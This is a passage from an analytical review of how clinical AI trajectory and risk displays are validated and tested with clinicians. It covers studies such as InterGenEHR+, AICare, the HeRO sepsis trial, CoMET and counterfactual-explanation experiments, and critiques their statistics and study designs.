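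GPT-4o's narrative also appears to break the prompt's instruction to treat a less intensive option as sufficient if the patient was predicted to reach the target range and stay there. It describes the no-treatment curve as reaching the range and the vasopressor curve as going above it, which seems to support no treatment, but it still favours the vasopressor. A busy reader could easily miss this because each paragraph sounds reasonable by itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the factual accuracy of such narratives against clinical guidelines.

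### Clinicians' ratings and automatic checks

Some developers ask clinicians to judge the output, rather than supplying the clinical story themselves. *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates artificial patients on VV-ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs are failing. The researchers used the records of 874 real patients. Four clinicians then rated trajectories generated for ten requested scenarios, such as acute kidney injury, on a scale from 1 to 5.

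| What the clinicians rated | Mean score | Pairs of clinicians giving the same score |
|---|---|---|
| All values physiologically possible | 4.20 | 38.3% |
| Clinically plausible patient | 4.10 | 51.7% |
| Trends consistent with one another | 3.90 | 43.3% |
| Representative of the requested scenario | 3.80 | 53.3% |
| Match with the request | 3.68 | 46.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trajectories are clinically plausible and broadly match the requests. But they don't mention any real patients' trajectories among those rated, so the scores have no baseline. Real trajectories might have scored 4.8, or 3.5. The clinicians didn't know which model had generated the trajectories, but this did little to prevent bias because the same model generated all of them.

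The agreement between clinicians is also weak evidence. Their two scores differed by at most one point in 87% to 93% of pairs, but chance alone would often produce scores this close when most scores are 4. For physiological possibility, the mean of 4.20 and standard deviation of 0.65 are consistent with, for example, 13% of the scores being 3, 54% being 4 and 33% being 5. Two people drawing scores at random from that mix would agree exactly 42% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians did. The ratings therefore don't show that the clinicians could tell better trajectories from worse ones.

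Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell generated trajectories from real ones. For the model that the clinicians rated, the classifier was right about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 88%.

Artificial patients can look more consistent than real ones, and Yang and colleagues themselves warn that "synthetic plausibility does not imply causal validity". Base excess, a measure of acid-base balance, can be calculated from two other blood values. In the real records, the recorded base excess differed from the calculated one by an average of 1.61 mmol/L, partly because of measurement and recording errors. In single-moment records from one of the simpler generators, the average difference was 1.25 mmol/L. A clinician who looked for internal consistency might therefore prefer the artificial patients.

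Pellegrini and colleagues automated the plausibility check for EHR2Path, their hour-by-hour simulator of hospital stays. A program counted values outside a permitted range, large jumps from one hour to the next, inconsistent blood pressure readings and frequent changes in medication. It applied the same rules to matched stretches of real records. Violations were rare in the simulations, and roughly as frequent as in the real records. This is better evidence of realism than the clinicians' ratings, because it compares the simulations with real patients.

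Plausibility is still weak evidence that a trajectory is right for a particular patient. Pellegrini and colleagues also tested whether the same version of the model could predict death in intensive care within 24 hours, using a test set in which half the patients died. The simulations predicted only 16% of the deaths, so most patients who were about to die received a simulated future in which they survived. A version trained specifically to predict outcomes identified 72% of the deaths, so the records did contain warning signs that the simulations missed. Range and jump checks can't detect this kind of error.

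### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. If the classifier recognises a bird and the map outlines the bird, the map looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on what the classifier had learned. They replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. A map that reflects learning should change a lot, because the network can no longer recognise anything.

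Some methods passed this test. But when the researchers randomised the later layers, the maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed and still outlined the object. The researchers pointed out that a simple edge detector, which isn't trained to recognise birds, produces similar outlines.

In 2021 Arun and colleagues applied the check to medicine in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, testing eight methods on chest X-rays. Each method failed at least one of their criteria, which included sensitivity to randomised weights. The same year Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the check's result depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, a good method may highlight it both before and after randomisation, because there is little else to highlight. In 2023 Binder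 and colleagues added in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that much of the signal from the earlier layers survives when the later ones are randomised, and that the check can favour noisy maps. The check is therefore better for raising suspicion about a method than for ranking methods.

The check would suit GITO's list of influential variables, which comes from a method called integrated gradients. For each variable, the method calculates:

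score = (patient's value − average value) × average sensitivity of the prediction to that variable

Because of the first factor, an unusual reading can get a high score even if the network's weights are random. Clinicians also expect unusual readings to matter, so the list could look sensible whatever the model had learned. Zhang and colleagues could randomise the weights and check whether the same five variables still rank highest.

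### Tests that a wrong curve could fail

A similar approach works for trajectories. The developer creates curves that ought to fail and finds out whether the judges notice.

In a *mismatched-curve test*, a clinician reads a patient's history and then tries to pick that patient's curve from five unmarked ones. The other four belong to patients with the same diagnosis and a similar starting pressure, so the first reading doesn't reveal the answer. A clinician who guessed would be right one time in five, and would get 13 or more of 40 cases right only about 4% of the time. If clinicians do no better than chance, the story was too loose to identify the right curve, so its fit with the patient's own curve means little.

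Developers can also mix in curves from a *randomised model*. A network with random weights might draw obviously absurd curves, so a stricter test is to train the same system on records in which the outcomes have been shuffled among patients. If clinicians rate the shuffled model's curves as highly as the real model's, the plausibility probably comes from the smoothing or the starting value. For GITO, Zhang and colleagues could run a simpler test by swapping the labels of the vasopressor and no-treatment curves before giving them to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o produced an equally fluent justification of the swapped curves, and clinicians accepted it, the fluency would be no evidence about the drug.

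*Writing down predictions in advance* prevents people from changing a story to fit the result. For P2, someone who had seen only the latent path could write that sepsis should produce a positive blood culture, whereas bleeding should produce a marked fall in haemoglobin. A colleague would then look for both in the record. For the septic shock patient, the developer could state beforehand that a mean pressure below 60 mmHg at hour six would count against the no-treatment curve. The prediction needs to differ from what a rival explanation would predict, since a vague one such as "the patient will improve" fits too many outcomes.

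A *blinded comparison with real courses* would give InterGenEHR+'s ratings the baseline they lack. Yang and colleagues could add real VV-ECMO patients to the set, display and average their data in the same way, and ask the same questions. If the real patients also scored about 4.1 for plausibility, the ratings would support the claim that the generated trajectories are realistic. That would be enough for some uses, such as teaching, but it would not validate a forecast for an individual, because another patient's real trajectory would score just as well.

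Finally, a computer can choose the cases by drawing, say, 30 patients at random. If the developer publishes all 30, readers will see the failures as well. If all 30 fit, the true rate of misfits is probably below 10%. Deaths are uncommon in many datasets (about 9% of the admissions in TrajSurv's), so the 30 cases might include only two or three patients who died. The developer should therefore also draw a separate sample of patients who died.

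### What expert judgement can catch

Defenders of expert review reply that it finds errors that accuracy scores miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives a good example from models of pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had lower death rates because many had gone straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment improved their chances. The pattern was real and helped the models make accurate predictions, but patients might have died if a hospital had used it to decide who could safely go home.

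The invented figures also support this reply. The probability that a curve was correct fell from 70% to 55% when it looked implausible, but rose only two points when it looked plausible. It therefore makes sense to use experts to find faults, even if their approval is weak evidence that a curve is correct.

Physiologically impossible values are the easiest faults to find. When the language model in InterGenEHR+ turned a request for a patient with acute kidney injury into settings for the generator, it set creatinine to rise from 2 to 150 mg/dL. Any intensive care doctor would reject that, but a simple range check would also catch it, since the system's own upper limit is 20 mg/dL. Experts add more when the fault is a relationship that nobody has written a rule for, as with asthma.

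Such a review works best when the experts make their predictions first. Zeng and colleagues found that rising creatinine and rising urea nitrogen move TrajSurv's latent state in similar directions, as expected, since both can indicate failing kidneys. Any kidney specialist would have been suspicious if the directions had been opposite, so the model could have failed this check. But the researchers also found that urea nitrogen and bicarbonate move the state in opposite directions, and one of the studies they cite in support was of extremely premature infants. With 53 inputs there are 1,378 possible pairs, and it is easy to find some that agree with a published result. It would be a much better test if an expert wrote down the expected direction for a few dozen pairs before seeing the model's results.

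Experts can catch a spurious cue only if the display shows it and it conflicts with something they know. The doctors noticed the asthma problem because they could see the effect of asthma separately. If a model predicts deterioration from the number of blood tests that worried staff have ordered, its blood pressure curve may still look plausible. An expert could notice the problem only if the display listed the number of tests among the inputs that affected the curve.

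## Measuring whether trajectory displays help clinicians

A valid curve doesn't necessarily improve care. If it shows blood pressure falling, for example, the team may already have noticed, or may have no better treatment to offer. To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't, and measure decisions or patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' opinions of the display.

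### The same patients with and without the curve

A risk curve adds several things to a patient's record at once. Researchers can separate them by showing the same patients on four versions of a screen.

| Version | What clinicians see | What a comparison with the previous version tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readings and notes | |
| 2 | The same, plus the model's current risk as a number | The model's prediction |
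| 3 | The same, plus its earlier predictions in a table | The history of predictions |
| 4 | The same predictions drawn as a curve | The curve's form |

A study that compares only the first version with the last can show that the whole package helps, but not that the curve does. If clinicians do equally well with the third and fourth versions, a table of numbers would be as good as the curve.

Clinicians vary greatly in skill, so each should ideally work both with and without the display. They would remember a patient they had just seen, so researchers can give them different patients in the two conditions or wait between sessions. *Using Real-Time Lung Visuals to Reduce Mental Strain and Improve Diagnosis Speed* (2026), a simulation study of a three-dimensional lung display, leaves 14 days between sessions so that memories of the first don't affect the second. Half the clinicians should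 start with the display, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

The study also needs cases where the model is wrong. Suppose clinicians working alone are right about 70% of patients. With the curve, they are right about 85% of the patients the model gets right, but only 40% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases:

- if the model is right for 80% of patients: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%
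- if the model is right for 50% of patients: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5%

The same display would seem helpful in one study and harmful in another if the studies differed in how often the model was wrong. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, then weight them by how often the model is wrong in practice.

Clinicians' answers are harder to judge when they are probabilities. If a patient's true risk of death is 40%, a clinician who estimates 40% has done well even if the patient dies. The *Brier score* allows for this by averaging the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better. If a patient dies, an estimate of 40% gives a squared difference of 0.36, and an estimate of 10% gives 0.81.

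A display can improve accuracy but make something else worse, so researchers should also measure confidence, time, workload and trust. They should compare confidence with accuracy, because if confidence rises as much for wrong answers as for right ones, clinicians have become surer of their mistakes. A shorter time per case may mean that the display is clear, or that clinicians have stopped checking. Workload is how demanding the task feels. The NASA-TLX, a common questionnaire, measures it by averaging six ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Trust questionnaires record people's opinions of a system, which may differ from how they use its advice.

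### AICare: more confidence, uncertain accuracy

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, took all five measurements for AICare, a system they developed for hospitals in China. AICare draws a risk curve across a patient's visits and overlays the most influential test results. It also lists risk factors, compares the patient with others and includes a language model's summary.

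The study had 16 participants, mostly doctors but also nurses and medical students. Thirteen worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) and estimated whether patients on long-term dialysis would die within a year. The other three were obstetricians, who estimated the risk of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby. Each participant assessed ten real patients, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. Nine started with AICare and seven with the summary.

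| Measure | Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 |
| Time per case | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | .774 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | .619 |

Participants were more confident with AICare and found the work less demanding. Their average trust score was 5.18 out of 7. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about 62% of the time if AICare had no effect (p = .619).

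The accuracy figures come from eight nephrology staff at one regional hospital, who got 25 of 40 assessments right without AICare and 29 of 40 right with it. Even if all 80 assessments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 30. A study would need about 340 assessments in each condition, or 68 clinicians with ten cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points.

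AICare's model also performed much worse on the study cases than in earlier tests. The nephrology model had an AUC of 0.898 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the records and tests it on the rest, but 0.643 on the regional hospital's ten study cases. An AUC from ten patients is very imprecise, and some of the drop is probably because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. Including these patients was a good decision, but the published accuracy figures combine them with the patients the model got right, so it is unclear whether participants noticed the model's errors or followed them.

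The data are also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues list five deaths and five survivors among this hospital's cases, but the model's reported scores are only possible with three deaths and seven survivors, the mix they list for the other nephrology department. Someone who called every patient low-risk would be right 50% of the time with the first mix and 70% with the second, so an accuracy of 72.5% would be well above that baseline with the first mix but barely above it with the second.

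Results by seniority are even less certain. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five senior clinicians and fell from 73.3% (11 of 15 assessments correct) to 60.0% (nine of 15) among three juniors. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having no more than five years' experience, but only one participant at this hospital fits that definition. Judging by the group sizes elsewhere in the paper, the other two juniors were most likely nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience. If so, the comparison is partly between doctors and nurses.

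The analysis of screen recordings includes the same three juniors, along with nine seniors. The seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 for the juniors (p < .001), and moved more often between past trends and current values. The seniors took slightly longer with AICare than without it, while the juniors took about a third less time, but neither change was significant. Zhu and colleagues interpret the seniors' behaviour as testing the model's reasoning. This is plausible, and one chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison". But the seniors could also have hovered because they had trouble reading the chart, which several participants called messy, too narrow or overwhelming.

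Participants rated the risk curve the most useful feature, at 82.8 out of 100, followed by the list of risk factors at 81.3. The scores are consistent with a scale that moves in steps of 25, so the gap amounts to one person choosing one step higher. The static summary had none of AICare's features, so the study cannot show which of them reduced workload or raised confidence. Participants also knew which system was new, and a researcher sat with them throughout, which may have led them to rate more generously.

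Given how poorly the model ranked the study patients, it is concerning that the system's transparency lets clinicians "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy", which Zhu and colleagues present as a strength. Some participants did spot faults, such as a summary that flagged digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. But that contradiction is obvious, and the study doesn't establish whether they would have noticed a risk curve that was moderately too low.

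### Partial acceptance of sepsis advice

For many treatment decisions nobody knows the right answer, so researchers can't score accuracy. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they made treatment decisions for four sepsis patients taken from old records. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the other nine were doctors completing their specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions.

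The clinicians used a version of AI Clinician Explorer, which plots a patient's vital signs and laboratory results over time and shows treatment recommendations from a model called the AI Clinician. The model assigns each patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, based on how earlier patients in that state fared. Sivaraman and colleagues trained their copy of the model on data from 18,143 patients.

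Each clinician treated one patient without AI and one with a text recommendation. For the third patient, the screen added a chart of the measurements that determined the patient's state. The fourth patient's screen instead compared five possible treatments. Line charts of the patient's course appeared in all four conditions, so the study tested advice shown alongside a trajectory and can't show what the trajectory contributed.

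On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also felt more confident with the chart. But neither explanation appeared to affect how often they chose the AI's recommendation. Everyone saw the four conditions in the same order, so some of the higher ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

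Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns in what the clinicians said and did:

- **Ignore:** the advice affected none of the clinician's decisions.
- **Negotiate:** the clinician weighed parts of the advice separately, and followed some while changing or delaying others.
- **Consider:** the clinician accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole.
- **Rely:** the clinician accepted at least part of the advice every time.

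Researchers who only count agreement can easily miss negotiation. For one patient, the AI recommended more fluid and more vasopressor. A clinician who gave the fluid but waited to see whether the patient's blood pressure recovered before increasing the vasopressor would have used the advice without fully following it. It is hard to say whether this is better or worse than following it fully, because the model's estimate applies only to the full combination of treatments.

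Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of its influence. Sivaraman and colleagues looked for moments where the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done. But for two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most of the senior physicians chose without seeing its advice. A clinician who agreed with the AI about those patients may have reached the same decision independently.

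### HeRO: a risk trend for premature infants

Randomised trials can test whether patients fare better when staff see a display. One of the largest followed premature infants, in whom the early signs of sepsis are subtle. In the hours or days before diagnosis, an infant's heart rate may vary less than usual and occasionally slow for a short time. The HeRO monitor uses these patterns to estimate the infant's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours, as a multiple of the average risk. It updates the estimate every hour and plots the past five days.

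*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of 3,003 infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, in nine intensive care units. The monitor calculated a risk score for every infant, but staff could see the scores for only half of them. The researchers told staff to examine an infant whose score was rising and to consider blood tests, but did not require any particular action.

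| Outcome | Risk hidden | Risk displayed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 (primary outcome) | 93.6 | 95.9 | .08 |
| Deaths | 152 of 1,489 (10.2%) | 122 of 1,500 (8.1%) | .04 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.0 | 15.7 | .31 |

A fall in deaths of 2.1 percentage points is a large benefit, equivalent to one life saved for every 48 infants monitored. But the trial's primary outcome did not improve significantly, and mortality was one of four secondary outcomes. The mortality result is also close to the conventional threshold for significance. In a simple comparison of the two death rates, one more death in the display group would have raised p from .049 to .058. Moorman, the trial's lead author, wrote in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (2022) that nobody can dispute the result without repeating the trial.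 This claim is too strong, but the trial remains the best evidence that displaying a risk trend can save lives.

The pattern of deaths supports the idea that the display helped staff treat infections. In the 30 days after a first proven case of sepsis, 61 of 379 infants died in the control group and 36 of 358 in the display group. This difference of 25 deaths accounts for most of the overall difference of 30. Staff who could see the risk took about 10% more blood cultures, which might have uncovered milder infections and made sepsis look less deadly. However, the display group had slightly fewer proven infections, so the extra cultures are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

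Later evidence is encouraging but limited. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* (King, Carlo and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among surviving infants who had weighed under 1,000 grams, disability rates were similar with the display (19.8%) and without it (17.9%). It also cites a Dutch study in which the effects of sepsis were less severe with HeRO, although the improvement in survival was not significant. King works for the company that makes the monitor, and two of the original trial's authors own shares in the company.

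### CoMET: a similar display for adults

Some of the same researchers then tested a display for adults, called Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories (CoMET). Every 15 minutes, it uses heart monitoring, vital signs and laboratory results to update its estimates of the risk of several kinds of deterioration. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a randomised trial on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. The researchers expected 10,424 admissions over 20 months.

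The trial randomised groups of rooms and re-randomised them every two months. In the display rooms, staff saw CoMET on monitors and in the patient's record. Research coordinators also discussed the trends on ward rounds, and nurses checked the scores when they took vital signs. If a score rose by two or more within three hours, the guideline suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor.

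The primary outcome was the number of hours without serious deterioration in the first 21 days, up to 504. Deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, or an unplanned intubation, operation or transfer to intensive care. A patient who went to intensive care in hour 26 would score 25, while one who died would score 0.

Two later publications probably describe CoMET's results, although the link is an inference. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* summarises a randomised trial with more than 10,400 patient visits, in which an AI tool continued to predict deterioration accurately during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) refers to a randomised trial in which an AI risk display did not improve patients' outcomes. If both refer to CoMET,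 its predictions were valid but the display was not shown to help.

A negative result on this outcome would not rule out a benefit. If CoMET prompted staff to move a patient to intensive care earlier, the patient might do better but would lose event-free hours. Most patients would also have the full 504 event-free hours with or without the display. By a simple calculation, if 5% of patients deteriorated and CoMET prevented one in five of those cases, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The CoMET trial planned for about 5,200, before subtracting the 11% whom the researchers expected to lose when patients changed rooms or rooms changed groups.

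*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* compared cardiac arrests before and after a 24-bed children's intensive care unit introduced the CoMET display. This comparison can't separate the display's effect from the effects of other changes in care over the same period.

### The curve, the information or the attention

If HeRO saved lives, the graph itself may have helped. Moorman writes that clinicians are often prompted to act more by the trend than by the size of the risk. This makes sense, because a score of four means more if it was one yesterday than if it has been four all week. There is also some evidence that presentation matters in general. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* reviewed 16 studies of redesigned patient monitors, most of which found some improvement in clinicians' performance.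 But the HeRO trial had no group whose staff saw the current score without the graph, so it can't show how much the graph contributed.

The information in HeRO's score is probably more important. Staff can't see the heart rate patterns by glancing at an ordinary monitor, and the medical record doesn't contain them. AICare's curve summarises test results that clinicians could already read in the static summary, so it could well reduce their workload but is less likely to show them something they didn't know. But new information isn't always enough. CoMET also analyses heart signals that staff can't interpret by eye, and it apparently failed to improve outcomes.

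Part of the reason may be that HeRO was designed for a narrower problem. A rising score in a premature infant suggests sepsis, so staff can take a blood culture and start antibiotics. On an adult heart ward, a rising score could mean bleeding, infection, heart failure or trouble breathing, and each needs a different response.

Either display could also help by making staff pay more attention. Moorman describes the display of changing risk as the only intervention in the HeRO trial, but the researchers had also told staff to examine infants with rising scores. An extra examination could reveal a problem even if the score had risen for no good reason. False alarms must have been common, since the average risk of proven sepsis in a 24-hour period was 0.62%, and even four times that is only about 2.5%. In the CoMET trial, coordinators on ward rounds and nurses' checks added even more attention,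 so if the trial had found a benefit, it would have been hard to tell how much came from the display.

A prediction is unlikely to help if nobody pays attention to it. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* studied 76 patients whose kidney transplants were working poorly. For half of them, doctors could open a prediction of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. About 39% of these patients reported discussing what would happen after a failure, compared with 40% of the others. Feedback after the trial suggested that few doctors had used the tool.

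Kim and colleagues studied DeepCARS, a system that calculates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs and alerts staff when its score reaches 90. In 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less common after the hospitals introduced it, and deaths in hospital were 15% less common. If DeepCARS caused these improvements, a simple alert can help without a detailed curve. But the study compared earlier patients with later ones, and several of the researchers work for the manufacturer. When the researchers compared similar patients from the same hospital and year, the reduction in deaths remained significant but the reduction in cardiac arrests did not.

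A trial could separate these explanations by randomising infants to different versions of HeRO. Staff might see the current score alone, the score with its graph, or only a request to examine the infant whenever the score rises. For a fourth group, the requests could come at random times, which would show how much extra attention helps when it isn't guided by risk.

Researchers would struggle to use deaths as the outcome of such a trial. If the graph accounted for half of HeRO's apparent benefit, it would lower mortality by about one percentage point, and detecting that would take roughly 12,000 infants in each group. The original trial took six years to enrol 3,003 infants. Researchers could instead measure how soon staff examine an infant after the score starts to rise, and how soon infants with sepsis receive antibiotics.

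## Measuring what what-if queries do to decisions

HeRO and CoMET show every clinician the same curve. A what-if display lets clinicians ask their own questions, such as how the septic patient's blood pressure would respond if they started the vasopressor two hours later. What they learn depends on which questions they ask and when they stop asking, as well as on the model.

Queries could improve decisions by letting a doctor test a hypothesis before acting on it. A doctor who suspects that the septic patient will recover without more vasopressor can compare the two curves to see whether the model predicts the same. Queries can also expose an odd rule that a model has learned. For example, adding asthma to a patient's record would have revealed the flaw in the pneumonia models, whereas a single forecast would not.

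Clinicians who can freely ask what-if questions can keep asking until they get a prediction that supports their view. They may also mistake the change in a prediction after editing an input for the effect of a treatment. Even a sensible question gets a misleading answer if the model's what-if curves aren't causally valid.

### Asking until the model agrees

Suppose a doctor wants to give the septic patient a vasopressor, but the what-if curve ends above the target range. The doctor tries a later start, then a shorter course, and finally gets a curve that ends at 80 mmHg. A colleague who sees only the last curve will think the model supported the plan.

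A hypothetical calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. The doctor's plans are right half the time. A what-if curve supports a right plan 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If the doctor asks once and the curve agrees, the probability that the plan is right rises from 50% to 73%:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73

If the doctor instead tries up to five versions of the question and stops at the first curve that supports the plan, the doctor will almost always find support for a right plan, but also for 83% of wrong plans (1 − 0.7⁵). A colleague who hears only that the model supported the plan should put the probability that the plan is right at 55%. If the colleague also hears that the first two curves contradicted the plan and the third supported it, the probability is 18%, far lower than before the doctor asked anything.

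These figures hold only if the answers are independent. A model's answers to similar questions share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the colleague still needs to know how many curves the doctor looked at. It is unclear how often clinicians search this way, because most experiments have given them fixed outputs.

A display could counter the habit by showing the opposing case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give users reasons to doubt the AI's answer. Showing them only when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because users stopped reading them closely. A what-if display could similarly add the no-treatment curve when a doctor has asked only about treatment, but this would need to be tested separately.

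### Mistaking an edit for a treatment

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with a total of 364 laypeople. In the first, counterfactual explanations made participants more likely to believe that the features an AI system used were causes in the real world, although the explanations gave them no good reason to believe this. In the second, telling participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

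Clinicians may be less likely to make this mistake when they know the treatment well. Few would stop a vasopressor because an edited record gave a lower predicted risk of death. They have less knowledge to check the result against when the query involves an unfamiliar combination of laboratory values. A warning about correlation is also awkward to add to a display like GITO's, because its curves are supposed to predict the effects of treatment.

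### What edits can reveal about a model

Several studies from before 2025 let clinicians examine a model by changing its inputs. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), users could change the probabilities of 13 abnormalities behind a diagnosis with sliders. The researchers measured trust through questionnaires and how often users agreed with the model. Agreement is a poor measure of whether the sliders helped, because a user who found a fault in the model by using them would agree with it less.

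*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested whether counterfactual explanations help radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years' experience, looked at 240 X-rays in which a model had detected one of six abnormalities. Half of the detections were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with heat maps and once with a short animation that gradually removed the features the model had relied on. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

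With the animation, the radiologists' confidence rose by 0.15 points for true positives (p = .01) and by 0.04 points for false positives (p = .57). The gap in confidence between true and false positives widened by only 0.11 points. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a p-value of about .23 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The radiologists found the animation more intuitive and felt more confident that the model was using the correct feature, but false positives remained hard to detect.

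The animation exposed some odd rules in the model. It sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin to give drugs, for a mass, and the animation revealed this by shrinking the port. Masses had the most favourable result of the six abnormalities, with confidence rising by 0.25 points for true positives and falling by 0.15 for false positives.

One radiologist also suspected that the model was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. Such a rule would often be right, since many patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, but it could miss patients who have not been treated yet. Discovering such a rule is therefore more useful for deciding whether to use the model than for judging one patient's X-ray.

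*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets users choose what to change in moving images of the heart, which the radiologists couldn't do with the animation. A user selects a part of the heart, such as the muscle around the left ventricle, and the software replaces it with the same part from another patient. A model that predicts high blood pressure then makes a new prediction from the combined image.

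High blood pressure tends to thicken the muscle of the left ventricle, so doctors would expect the model's predictions to depend on that muscle. But replacing the muscle alone changed none of 3,318 predictions, while replacing the cavity inside it changed 16%. The edit may explain this result. A paediatric cardiologist who evaluated the software pointed out that the muscle and the cavity share a boundary, so it is impossible to change one without changing the other. The model probably doesn't ignore the muscle, because replacing it along with the right ventricle's cavity changed more predictions (23%) than replacing that cavity alone (15%).

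The cardiologist and a data scientist both found the software easier to interpret than existing methods. But the cardiologist objected that some of the combined images were clinically implausible. One had a double wall in the right ventricle, and the cardiologist said of the edited images, "that's not what a real person looks like". Patient trajectories can be implausible in the same way. If a doctor changes the septic patient's blood pressure to 90 mmHg but leaves every other sign of shock in the record, the model has to make a prediction for a patient who could hardly exist.

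MiMICRI also makes it easy for users to search for examples that support what they already believe. With 79 other patients and seven combinations of heart parts, a user can make 553 edits to one image. About 16% of the edits in the researchers' demonstration changed the prediction, so a user could probably find an example to support almost any view of the model. Guo and colleagues also counted the edits that did not change the prediction, which is a good safeguard.

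### Less reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew studied whether counterfactual explanations make people follow wrong AI advice less often. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. They rated each movement, saw the AI's rating with an explanation, and could then change their own rating.

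Each participant used two versions of the system, with eight videos in each. One version charted the three measurements that most influenced the AI's rating. The other added text explaining how those measurements would have to change for the AI's rating to change. This text was fixed, so participants couldn't ask their own questions. The AI was wrong about five of the eight videos in each version.

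Participants followed wrong ratings less often with the added text, but they also followed right ones less often:

| Change with the added text | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rating | 11 fewer of 35 (31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (56 points) |
| Followed a right rating | 6 fewer of 21 (29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (13 points) |
| Made the right decision | 5 more of 56 | 24 more of 80 |

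Lee and Chew describe the result as a 21% reduction in over-reliance, but that figure is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136), and it depends heavily on how often the AI was wrong. The therapists' reliance fell by almost the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so the text seems to have made them more sceptical in general rather than better at spotting errors. If the AI had been right about 80% of the videos and the therapists had reacted the same way, their share of right decisions would have been about 17 percentage points lower with the text than without it. The laypeople's share would have stayed about the same.

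These are small numbers, and people might react differently to an AI that is usually right. In earlier tests, the AI's F1 scores were 93% for range of motion and 79% for unnecessary movements of other joints, so it looked much less reliable in the study than it normally is.

Participants rated their trust at 73.8 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45.2 with the text. Lee and Chew note that the lower score is closer to the AI's accuracy in the study, 37.5%. But participants also found the version with the text less useful and more frustrating, and therapists took 70 seconds per video with it, compared with 49 without. Perhaps participants trusted the AI less because the text annoyed them. Repeating the study with an AI that is mostly right would help test this explanation, because well-judged trust should then rise.

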